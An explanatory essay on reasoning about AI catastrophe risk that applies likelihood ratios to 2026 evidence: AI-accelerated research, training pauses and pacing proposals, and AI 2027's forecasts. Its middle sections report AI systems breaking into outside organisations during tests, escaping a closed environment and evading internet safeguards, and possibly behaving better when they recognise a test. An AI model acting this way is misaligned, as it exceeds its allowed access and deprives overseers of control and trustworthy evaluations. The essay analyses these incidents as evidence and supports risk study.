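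Carlsmith avoids the most obvious versions of these errors. His probabilities are conditional, they go as high as 95%, and he makes a small allowance for other routes. Some critics still think his framework pushes estimates down. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland objects that it directs attention to avoiding catastrophe by 2070, when the real goal is to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. A world that reached 2070 intact but still in great danger would meet only the first standard. Lifland compares this to Nate Soares's complaint that it might be more natural to treat the risk as having many alternative routes.

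Carlsmith replied in the discussion of his draft report that leaving a claim whole can also mislead, because people may overlook how many things have to be true for it to hold. For "AI takes over the world" to come true, someone has to build a system capable of it, the system has to seek power, and every attempt to stop it has to fail, yet it is easy to imagine as a single event.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes a matching fault in lists of alternatives, where adding more ways for something to happen can make it seem almost certain. Ten independent routes to catastrophe with a 10% chance each give a total risk of about 65%. If the true chance of each is 2%, the total is about 18%.

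Optimists can make the same mistake with safeguards. If four safeguards each have a 50% chance of working, multiplying their chances of failure gives a risk of 6.25%. With ten, the risk falls below 0.1%. Someone could get from four to ten by splitting safeguards, for example by counting "interpretability tools", "AI lie detectors" and "monitoring of internal reasoning" separately, even if all three would fail against an AI that had learned to hide its plans.

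As a check for such errors, Carlsmith restates his argument in an appendix with fewer premises, and also in terms of what would have to be false for humanity to avoid this catastrophe. A person who gets 5% from six premises and 15% from three has found an inconsistency in their beliefs. They could reconsider how likely each of the steps combined in the shorter version would be if all the earlier steps had happened. If the two answers then agree, the person's beliefs are more consistent, but not necessarily correct.

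## What evidence from 2025 and 2026 does to the weights

Only evidence about the world can correct probabilities that are consistent but wrong. There was a lot of it in the second half of 2026. AI sped up the work of the people who build it, AI systems broke into outside organisations during tests, and leading developers paused some of their training. People who fear catastrophe and those who doubt it can both cite these events, so it helps to measure how strongly each event supports either view.

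### How an observation changes a credence

An observation favours one future over another only if it is more probable on the way to the first than on the way to the second. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable it is. To update a credence, write it as odds and multiply:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone has a 10% credence in conflict, which is odds of 1 to 9. If an AI system then does something three times as likely when conflict is coming as when it isn't, the odds become 3 to 9, a credence of 25%. If the event is only 1.2 times as likely, the odds become 1.2 to 9 and the credence rises to about 12%, however alarming the event feels.

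People who treat bad news as evidence also have to treat its absence as evidence. Suppose a serious incident has a 90% chance of happening this year if conflict is coming and a 60% chance if it isn't. An incident raises the 10% credence to about 14%, and a year without one lowers it to about 3%. A year without an incident is much less reassuring if incidents are improbable either way. With chances of 5% and 1%, an incident raises the credence to about 36%, but a year without one lowers it only to 9.6%. MIRI can consistently hold that good behaviour from today's AI means little and bad behaviour means a lot, but only if it thinks bad behaviour was improbable to begin with.

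Ratios can be multiplied together only when the observations are independent. Two independent observations, each with a ratio of 3, would raise the 10% credence to 50%, but two news reports about the same study should raise it only to 25%. This matters here because much of the recent evidence on AI progress comes from one company's internal data.

### Whether AI is becoming powerful enough

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, along with data on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It measured progress with an index of benchmark scores. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (The Indian Express)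 reports that the index for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. By that estimate, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, it would have risen only to about 1.2 without AI assistance.

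These figures are less certain than the confidence interval suggests. The estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, as Lorica points out. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, making any later pace look fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports both caveats, along with METR's warning that the estimate could be too low if AI takes over more research tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

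Anthropic reports far larger gains in its own productivity. In September its Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to its code, and in the third quarter its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Employees using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, though METR considered those informal polls very weak evidence. Yet Anthropic's models improved only about twice as fast, although the comparison is rough because the figures cover different periods. Most of the extra output evidently did not turn into better models. Narayanan and Kapoor's normal-technology view predicts this kind of gap between what AI can produce and what the output achieves. Still, doubling the pace of a leading laboratory is a large effect for systems that work mostly as assistants.

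In November Anthropic went further and declared that it had met a threshold in its safety policy concerning AI doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the declaration in an amended share prospectus. Anthropic based it on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model did not seem to have met the threshold. The declaration is a forecast that draws on much of the same data as METR's study, so it adds little independent evidence about capability. It does show that evidence can arrive late, since Anthropic admits in the prospectus that it has in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

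The effect on someone's credences depends on how much they trust the measurement. Suppose someone starts with a 30% credence that AI progress will plateau by 2030, 50% that it will continue steadily and 20% that it will accelerate sharply. The table gives two invented sets of chances that METR would report a doubling in each scenario. The first set assumes the index is a good guide to progress, and the second assumes it is a noisy one.

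| Trajectory | Credence before | Chance of the result, good index | Credence after | Chance of the result, noisy index | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau by 2030 | 30% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 21% |
| Steady progress | 50% | 30% | 50% | 30% | 52% |
| Sharp acceleration | 20% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 28% |

The chance of seeing faster progress under a plateau is never zero, because progress could speed up for a year or two and then reach a limit. METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would be a major obstacle over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study.

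One form of Limited AI, the claim that AI will stay too weak to threaten anyone because progress will soon stall, is therefore less probable than it was in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that the field was nowhere near worrying self-improvement has also become harder to defend. Their claim that people can decide how much power a capable system gets is almost unaffected, because test scores don't measure authority. Revenue is somewhat better evidence on that point. Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), so customers are adopting the technology quickly. But revenue doesn't show whether they are buying an assistant or handing over decisions.

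Pessimists draw a much stronger conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi says that a naive extrapolation puts full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance, less than a year away. He changed his views only slightly because he had expected something like this result. This is reasonable, since the same evidence should move a credence less when it is already high. A likelihood ratio of 3 moves a credence of 20% to 43%, but it moves a credence of 90% only to 96%. He also thinks that people who were surprised by the report had previously made a mistake. That may be true, but people can also be surprised by an event they had reasonably thought unlikely.

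A sceptic can answer that AI still can't make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. That is how Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's conclusion in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sarma and colleagues had named two observations that should make people revise their assumptions about slow progress: AI completing multiweek software projects by itself, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Neither has clearly happened at Anthropic. Claude writes nearly all the code, but people still direct the research, and code is only part of it.

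Those two observations would help a lot in deciding between the views. If AI carries out whole research projects in 2027 and the pace of improvement doubles again, it will be hard to argue that AI assistance has a natural ceiling. If the pace settles at around twice its old rate while the amount of AI-written code keeps growing, the bottlenecks that sceptics describe will look real. Sarma and colleagues warn that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years and that test questions leak into training data, so the second result would be convincing only if it were measured on fresh, messy tasks.

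### Whether systems act against their developers' intentions

Four leading developers disclosed in 2026 that their AI systems had broken into outside organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists these cases. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that an internal OpenAI model also got round safeguards meant to keep it off the internet.

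| Developer | Date | What the AI did | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Disclosed 21 July | Broke into Hugging Face, an AI start-up | Hugging Face had detected the intrusion a week earlier |
| Anthropic | Disclosed 30 July | Broke into three organisations | Staff found the cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs |
| Meta | Disclosed 5 August | Broke into another company | A misconfigured cybersecurity test gave it internet access |
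| Google | Disclosed 18 September | Broke into three companies in May | A test of its hacking ability; Google disclosed it after a newspaper's inquiry |
| OpenAI | September | Gained unauthorised internet access | An internal model circumvented security safeguards |

These incidents are strong evidence that AI systems don't reliably stay within the limits their developers intend, but much weaker evidence about why. One explanation is *correctable error*, in which a system pursues its task further than anyone intended, and developers can find and fix the fault. The other is an early stage of conflict, in which a system has goals of its own that set it against people and would lead it to resist correction. A system asked to hack a practice target might attack a real one under either explanation. If the chance of that is 30% under correctable error and 36% under conflict, the likelihood ratio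 is 1.2, so seeing such an attack raises a 10% credence in conflict to about 12%.

The September incident at OpenAI is more informative. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment. Another breach within weeks is less likely if such faults are easy to correct. Suppose the chance of one was 20% if they are easy to correct and 50% if they are hard. That ratio of 2.5 would raise a 50% credence that they are hard to correct to about 71%. The increase would be smaller if the company was also monitoring more closely by September, since closer monitoring finds more breaches. Even if the faults are hard to correct, that doesn't mean any system has set itself against people.

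On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers had raised safety concerns. The company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The halt fits correctable error better than conflict, but only modestly. Staff noticed a problem and management acted on it before the public got the model, which is what successful human oversight would look like. The halt is also bad news about alignment, because OpenAI was not satisfied with how one of its most advanced models behaved after training.

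Anthropic counted break-ins at three organisations in 141,000 runs, or roughly one for every 47,000 runs. At that rate, a million similar runs would produce about 21. But most of the runs may have given Claude no real opportunity to reach an outside organisation, so the rate among those that did may be much higher. Nobody can work out an industry-wide rate from these disclosures, because they come from companies that chose to look or that a journalist had asked. The count is also uncertain. In another case from September, the research lab Transluce reported attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. It said the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but would not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

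The developers' own assessments weigh against these incidents. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rates the expected harm from known misalignment in its models as low. It also rates it "very unlikely" that the models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Four arguments support the second rating: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes deliberately designed to go wrong, the particular training these models received, and tests of their alignment. Anthropic says each argument alone supports only a rating of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

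Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't fail together. Suppose someone starts at 50%, and each argument cuts the odds of hidden misalignment to a third. Four independent arguments would lower the credence to about 1.2% (odds of 1 to 81). If all four repeat one observation, the credence falls only to 25%. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, both the experience with earlier models and the new alignment tests could be misleading.

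The report is also less reassuring about what would happen if hidden, pervasive misalignment did exist. Anthropic thinks catastrophic harm from it is only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, but calls mitigation "likely" for misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. Most of the reassurance therefore depends on the claim that hidden, pervasive misalignment is absent. As a partial outside check, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. Those models may already be out of date, however, and the finding is consistent with a high risk from their successors.

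Together, the incidents raise the probability that powerful AI will be hard to keep within limits. Conflict gains a little weight, because poorly controlled systems create more ways for a conflict to start. Catastrophe gains less, because nothing in these cases shows a system that could have defeated an attempt to stop it. Strictly controlled AI, which one version of the limited-AI future depends on, loses more weight than either scenario gains.

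A pessimist can reply that a system able to defeat such an attempt would have good reason to hide its intentions, so today's clumsy breaches are the only warning people will get. An optimist can reply that these systems were doing what testers had trained and asked them to do, in environments people had set up badly, and that almost all the runs produced no break-in. The two would have to disagree about how likely a system is to conceal a breach from its own developers when no task calls for concealment, and to keep doing so after training meant to stop it. Repeated cases would be much more probable under conflict than under correctable error. If instead breaches fell steadily as the same tests were run on several new generations of models, with internet access that looked real, the pessimist would have to explain why control would still fail in the case that matters most.

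### Whether people can coordinate

A cultural plateau, or lasting research ban, requires rivals to stop together and not restart. Until 2026 there was hardly any evidence on whether leading developers would even slow down, but they have since done so several times. After OpenAI's pause in August, Anthropic temporarily halted some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, because its agents had also taken unauthorised action on the internet during tests (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models again in September.

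Public calls to slow down followed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that companies should improve capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development.

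On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and that it would wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. That makes it better evidence of restraint than the pauses that followed break-ins, because a company that has just lost control of its agents has to stop and repair its systems whether or not it would ever agree to a treaty.

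A delay that outsiders can't observe is weak evidence. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin, and that the company's October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. New Claude models came out on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. The essay concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so there probably was some delay. Anthropic also gave up some revenue, since it paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

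The 14-day wait is short, but its effect depends on how quickly one model follows another. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, roughly one every six weeks. If each had to wait 14 days before helping to build the next, a 42-day cycle would grow to at most 56 days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require of every frontier developer would stretch it to between 102 and 132 days, about two and a half to three times as long. These are upper limits, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six generations separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the point of greatest danger. The voluntary wait would then add 84 days in all. He compares the offer to a driver near a hidden cliff who slows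 from 90 km/h to 85.

Whether rivals will go further without a government forcing them is partly a question of incentives, which Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study with a mathematical model. Two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, from a speed of 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between those limits. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. Suppose the firms start level with each other and with safety, their profits grow at a rate k if both race, and racing brings a constant disaster risk λ. Pacing themselves to safety research pays them at least as well as racing only if

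λ ≥ (1 − g) × k

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by going slower. If racing makes profits grow by 10% a year and going safely is half as fast, the firms give up 5% a year, so they prefer to race unless the risk is at least 5% a year. Firms that cared only about profit would therefore accept a risk of 4% a year, which adds up to about a one-in-three chance of disaster within a decade.

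At intermediate levels of risk, the model has two stable outcomes, in which both firms race or both hold back, because each firm does what it expects the other to do. Public commitments could help here by changing those expectations. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger hidden lead before its rival responds. Anthropic illustrates the problem, since much of METR's evidence for acceleration comes from models that no competitor has seen. Fudenberg and Koh also note that pacing becomes easier if firms care about the harm to everyone else.

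The agreements between governments and companies are weak evidence for a halt. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence encourages steps similar to Anthropic's decision to let outside evaluators work inside the company. An enforceable halt would require inspection, but companies can also accept inspectors and keep racing. The United States has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and has encouraged further cooperation. But the United States and the Soviet Union set up their own hotline in 1963 and went on building nuclear weapons for decades, so such a hotline is almost as likely without a halt as with one. Somewhat more encouragingly, Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, this weakens one of the main reasons American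 companies give for refusing to stop.

The clearest evidence against a negotiated halt is that Amodei himself calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great and that safe development is possible. Observer reports that Anthropic has also committed itself to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure and much of it running to 2045. These contracts make it expensive to stop, but they don't prove that Anthropic will keep training stronger models, because it could use the computers to run existing ones.

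Suppose someone gives a lasting ban a 30% chance. The pauses and the public support for slowing down might be 1.5 times as probable if a ban is coming as if it isn't, which would raise their estimate to 39%. The spending commitments and the explicit rejection of a halt might be only 0.7 times as probable if a ban is coming, which would bring the estimate back to 31%. Other people will choose different ratios, but they will find it hard to justify a large change in either direction. The evidence has raised the probability of a slower and more closely inspected route to powerful AI more than that of a ban. This makes futures in which people correct systems as they go more likely, but it does nothing to keep AI limited in the long run.

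Häggström and thezvi think Anthropic is racing and calling it caution. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic's strategy of leading the field in order to raise its safety standards also induces others to race towards superintelligence. Supporters can answer that within four months the leading companies went from competing on speed to publicly proposing limits on it. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

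January 2027 will be a small test of whether companies can restrain themselves, since Amodei has promised to extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security. An extension that outside evaluators confirm, while a competitor releases a stronger model, would be much more likely if companies can restrain themselves than if they can't. A law imposing the 60-to-90-day wait on every American developer would be stronger evidence, and a matching rule in China, with inspectors to check it, would be the first real sign that a lasting halt is possible.

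## When near-certainty about one future is justified

Some people are so sure of their view of AI that a year like 2026 hardly changes it. Yudkowsky and Soares think it almost certain that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, mainly superforecasters, put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%. Both claims could be true if nobody builds superintelligence this century, but each leaves very little room for error.

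### The chance that the argument is wrong

An argument can make an outcome 99% likely only if the argument itself is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the formula that links conditional and unconditional claims, with the argument's soundness as the condition. Write X for the outcome and A for the argument being sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

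Suppose an argument implies a 99% probability of catastrophe. Someone thinks the argument is 70% likely to be sound, and would put the chance of catastrophe at 10% without it. Their overall probability should be 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.10 × 0.3, or about 72%. Even if the argument made catastrophe certain, the total would rise only to 73%. To reach 95%, this person would have to be about 96% sure that the original argument is sound.

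The same discount applies to arguments for safety. If an argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the other two figures stay the same, the total is 3.7%. If it puts the chance at zero, the total is still 3%. The 10% fallback accounts for most of the first total and all of the second, and it is the hardest of the three numbers to justify.

Ord and his co-authors developed the formula to assess the risk from particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One safety study put the risk from a collider at Brookhaven, New York, at less than two in a billion per year. The estimate relied on about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

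The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety case. The case relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions for billions of years. But people can only live on a planet that has survived, so they would observe this even if most planets had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the problem and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion that the collider was safe held up.

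Some physicists have claimed far more certainty than that. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a leading safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The collider has since run for years without disaster, but that doesn't show the figure was right, because the same result would have been very likely if the risk had been one in a thousand.

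Physicists can make large errors even when lives are at stake. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15 megatons because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Arguments about superintelligence rely on theory that is much less settled, and nobody can test them in full.

The formula applies to an argument's conclusion. A person's considered credence should already allow for mistakes, so it should not be discounted again. But the credence does limit how likely that person can think a mistake is. If the sceptics would put the risk at 3% should their reasons fail, their total of 0.12% implies at most a 4% chance of failure (0.0012 ÷ 0.03). Someone who is 99% sure of catastrophe, but would put it at 10% if their argument were flawed, can allow at most about a 1.1% chance of a flaw (0.01 ÷ 0.9).

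### What overconfidence costs

The logarithmic score shows how often a confident claim has to come true to be worth making. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened:

| Stated probability | Penalty if the claim is true | Penalty if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 1.20 |

Under a natural-log scoring rule, a forecaster who says 99% instead of 70% gains 0.35 points if the claim is true and loses 3.40 if it is false. Saying 99% therefore gives a better average score only if such claims come true more than about 91% of the time. Likewise, giving a catastrophe a 1% chance instead of 30% gives a better average score only if such catastrophes fail to occur more than about 91% of the time.

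Near-certainty also makes further evidence seem worthless. Suppose an experiment could produce a result that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is not coming as if it is. That result would lower a 70% credence to 19%, but a 99% credence only to 91%. Someone who would support the same policies at 91% and 99% has no reason to pay for the experiment, so if 99% was a mistake, they are less likely to find out. Equally strong evidence for catastrophe would raise the sceptics' 0.12% only to about 1.2%.

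Near-certainty can also remove the reasons to hedge. Suppose an emergency shutdown system costs 2 and prevents a loss of 100 if AI turns out to be dangerous. It is not worth buying if the risk is 1%, but it is worth buying at 3.7%, the risk after allowing for a flawed argument. Similarly, suppose a retraining programme costs 2 and is worth 100, but only if humanity survives. Someone 99% sure of catastrophe would value it at 1 and turn it down, while someone 72% sure would value it at 28.

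### Why a detailed story feels likely

A vivid story can also make people too confident. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told 142 students about Linda, a 31-year-old woman who was outspoken and very bright, and had cared deeply about discrimination at university. They asked the students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*.

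Professional forecasters made this mistake too. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group to estimate the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion.

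The invasion made the break in relations easier to imagine by giving the forecasters a reason for it. Detailed stories about AI work in a similar way. A story with ten developments, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has only about an 11% chance of coming true in full. Yet each development may make the next seem more natural, as in Tetlock's scenario experiments.

Counting cases can reduce the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone. When Tversky and Kahneman asked people about heart attacks in a health survey, 65% committed the fallacy when estimating percentages, but only 25% did when estimating how many of 100 men had suffered a heart attack. Readers of a story about AI could imagine 100 futures and ask how many contain every event in the story.

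The fallacy does not make the general outcome improbable. Showing that one account of an AI takeover is far-fetched rules out very little, because a takeover could happen in many other ways.

### How people read *AI 2027*

The best-known detailed story about advanced AI is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. In the story, AI automates coding early in 2027, then automates AI research, and reaches superintelligence by December. In one of the two endings, the United States and China keep racing, and misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the leading American company slows down for a few months and aligns its systems.

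The authors called the scenario their best guess. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that they tried to choose the most likely course for the main developments, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. For example, he recalled giving the AI's particular goals in the story a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. He also put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%. If those two judgments are independent, at most about 10% of takeovers would involve both the story's goals and human extinction.

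Lifland gave a good reason for including unlikely events. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, but there is about a 52% chance that it happens at least once in two years. Writers who choose the most likely event at every step will therefore write a story that is too uneventful.

The authors gave *AI 2027* two endings partly because they worried that one ending would make them look too confident, but the title had that effect anyway. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists articles in the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror that implied the authors had been confident about 2027. When *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks,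 was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031.

Part of the confusion came from mixing up the most likely year with the median. Someone might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think it 80% likely that AGI will arrive later. The authors considered 2027 one of the most likely years, or close to it, but several newspapers compared it with the later medians and overstated how much the authors had changed their minds.

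### How the predictions have held up

The AI Futures Project has graded its own predictions several times. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. The group had predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, but the best score was 74.5%. However, OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

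The overall grade was 58% to 66% when averaged over categories and 75% when averaged over individual predictions. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace, and these raised the second average.

By August the authors put the pace at 70% to 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). This grade is not directly comparable with the first, because they had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores that had come in low. Among the misses they acknowledged was that the Chinese government, unlike in the story, had not merged the country's AI projects into a national effort. Their largest error was about how much public attention AI would get, though they suspected the survey they had used was a poor measure.

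METR's study of Anthropic then changed forecasts. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI research five months ahead of the story's schedule. All of them now expected a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

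The news article *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) had a headline saying that superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when events take longer.

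Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 at publication and had moved to the end of 2030 by January 2026. The group's expectations then moved sharply earlier again. It is reasonable to revise a forecast when the evidence changes, but forecasts that move by years within months give little support to near-certainty about a date, which the group never claimed.

The grades also mostly measure the pace of AI progress. The two endings share a story until late 2027, so events that match it can't favour either ending. A reader impressed by the predictions about coding and revenue has reason to take the authors' next predictions about capability seriously, but has learned little about whether AI would kill everyone.

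### When confidence is reasonable

Doubt about arguments should have limits. If people could never trust a probability below one in a million, nobody could run a lottery. Ord and colleagues also consider the objection that their formula would forbid even dropping a pencil, because no argument for its safety is perfect. They reply that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two tiny risks cancel out.

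Theory can also justify confidence about something nobody has seen. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that there must be another planet, and predicted its position. Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position on his first night of searching. Le Verrier later used the same theory and much the same method to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit by a planet closer to the Sun, but no such planet exists. Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the irregularities. Nobody could have told just by checking Le Verrier's calculations that he was right about Neptune but wrong about the planet near Mercury.

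People can sometimes predict a result without knowing the details. Kovarik and colleagues imagine someone who builds a rocket, points it straight at the Moon and expects it to land there. A critic who knows that the Moon will have moved before the rocket arrives can be fairly sure the rocket will miss, without knowing where it will end up. Yudkowsky and Soares claim to have this kind of knowledge about superintelligence. But the critic can watch the Moon move and measure the rocket's speed, whereas nobody can yet measure how rarely training produces safe goals in a superintelligence.

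Too much modesty can also make forecasts less accurate. If a forecaster says 70% about claims that come true 99% of the time, the average logarithmic penalty is 0.37, compared with 0.06 for saying 99%. In 2025 Lifland's model gave a median date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, an AI that surpasses the best human programmers. He moved his own median to 2030 to allow for unknown errors, and in August 2026 he still thought the later date looked more accurate. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the model's date was already too late, and his adjustment increased the error.

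That does not contradict the argument from model error. Correcting an error in a model can move a predicted date earlier or later, but it can lower a probability of 99% far more than it can raise it.

### Four tests for a high credence

A very high credence is easier to defend if it meets these tests.

- **Independent lines of support.** The main safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes it made would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays. If both arguments failed, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The safety case fails only if all three arguments do.
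- **Successful earlier predictions.** The best ones are predictions that rival views got wrong. Kokotajlo published a scenario in 2021 that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* called a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, also worked on *AI 2027*, so an outside judge would be more persuasive.
- **Stability when the futures are divided differently.** Sarma and colleagues report that a survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Someone who is nearly certain that AI will stay limited until 2100 should check that they would still be nearly certain if the question were about tasks instead of jobs.
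- **A named observation that would lower the credence.** *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It judges three of the essay's main predictions to be on track and one clearly wrong, and leaves four undecided. It also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

Methods that agree can be less independent than they look. In August, Kokotajlo became more confident because three ways of predicting when AI would automate coding gave nearly the same date. The methods started from different measures, but he had chosen the inputs for all three, and they all ran through the same larger model. The authors acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

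The arguments that superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone are not very independent of one another. In Barrett and colleagues' reconstruction, the conclusion requires every subclaim to be true, so one subclaim can't make up for the failure of another. The analogy with evolution and the argument that safe goals are rare could also fail together, since both assume that developers can't steer training well.

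Yudkowsky has a better record on the speed of progress. In early 2022 he put the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 above 16%. Later that year, superforecasters put it at 2.3%. But no prediction has yet come true that strongly supports the view that training almost always produces lethal goals over the view that it produces correctable faults.

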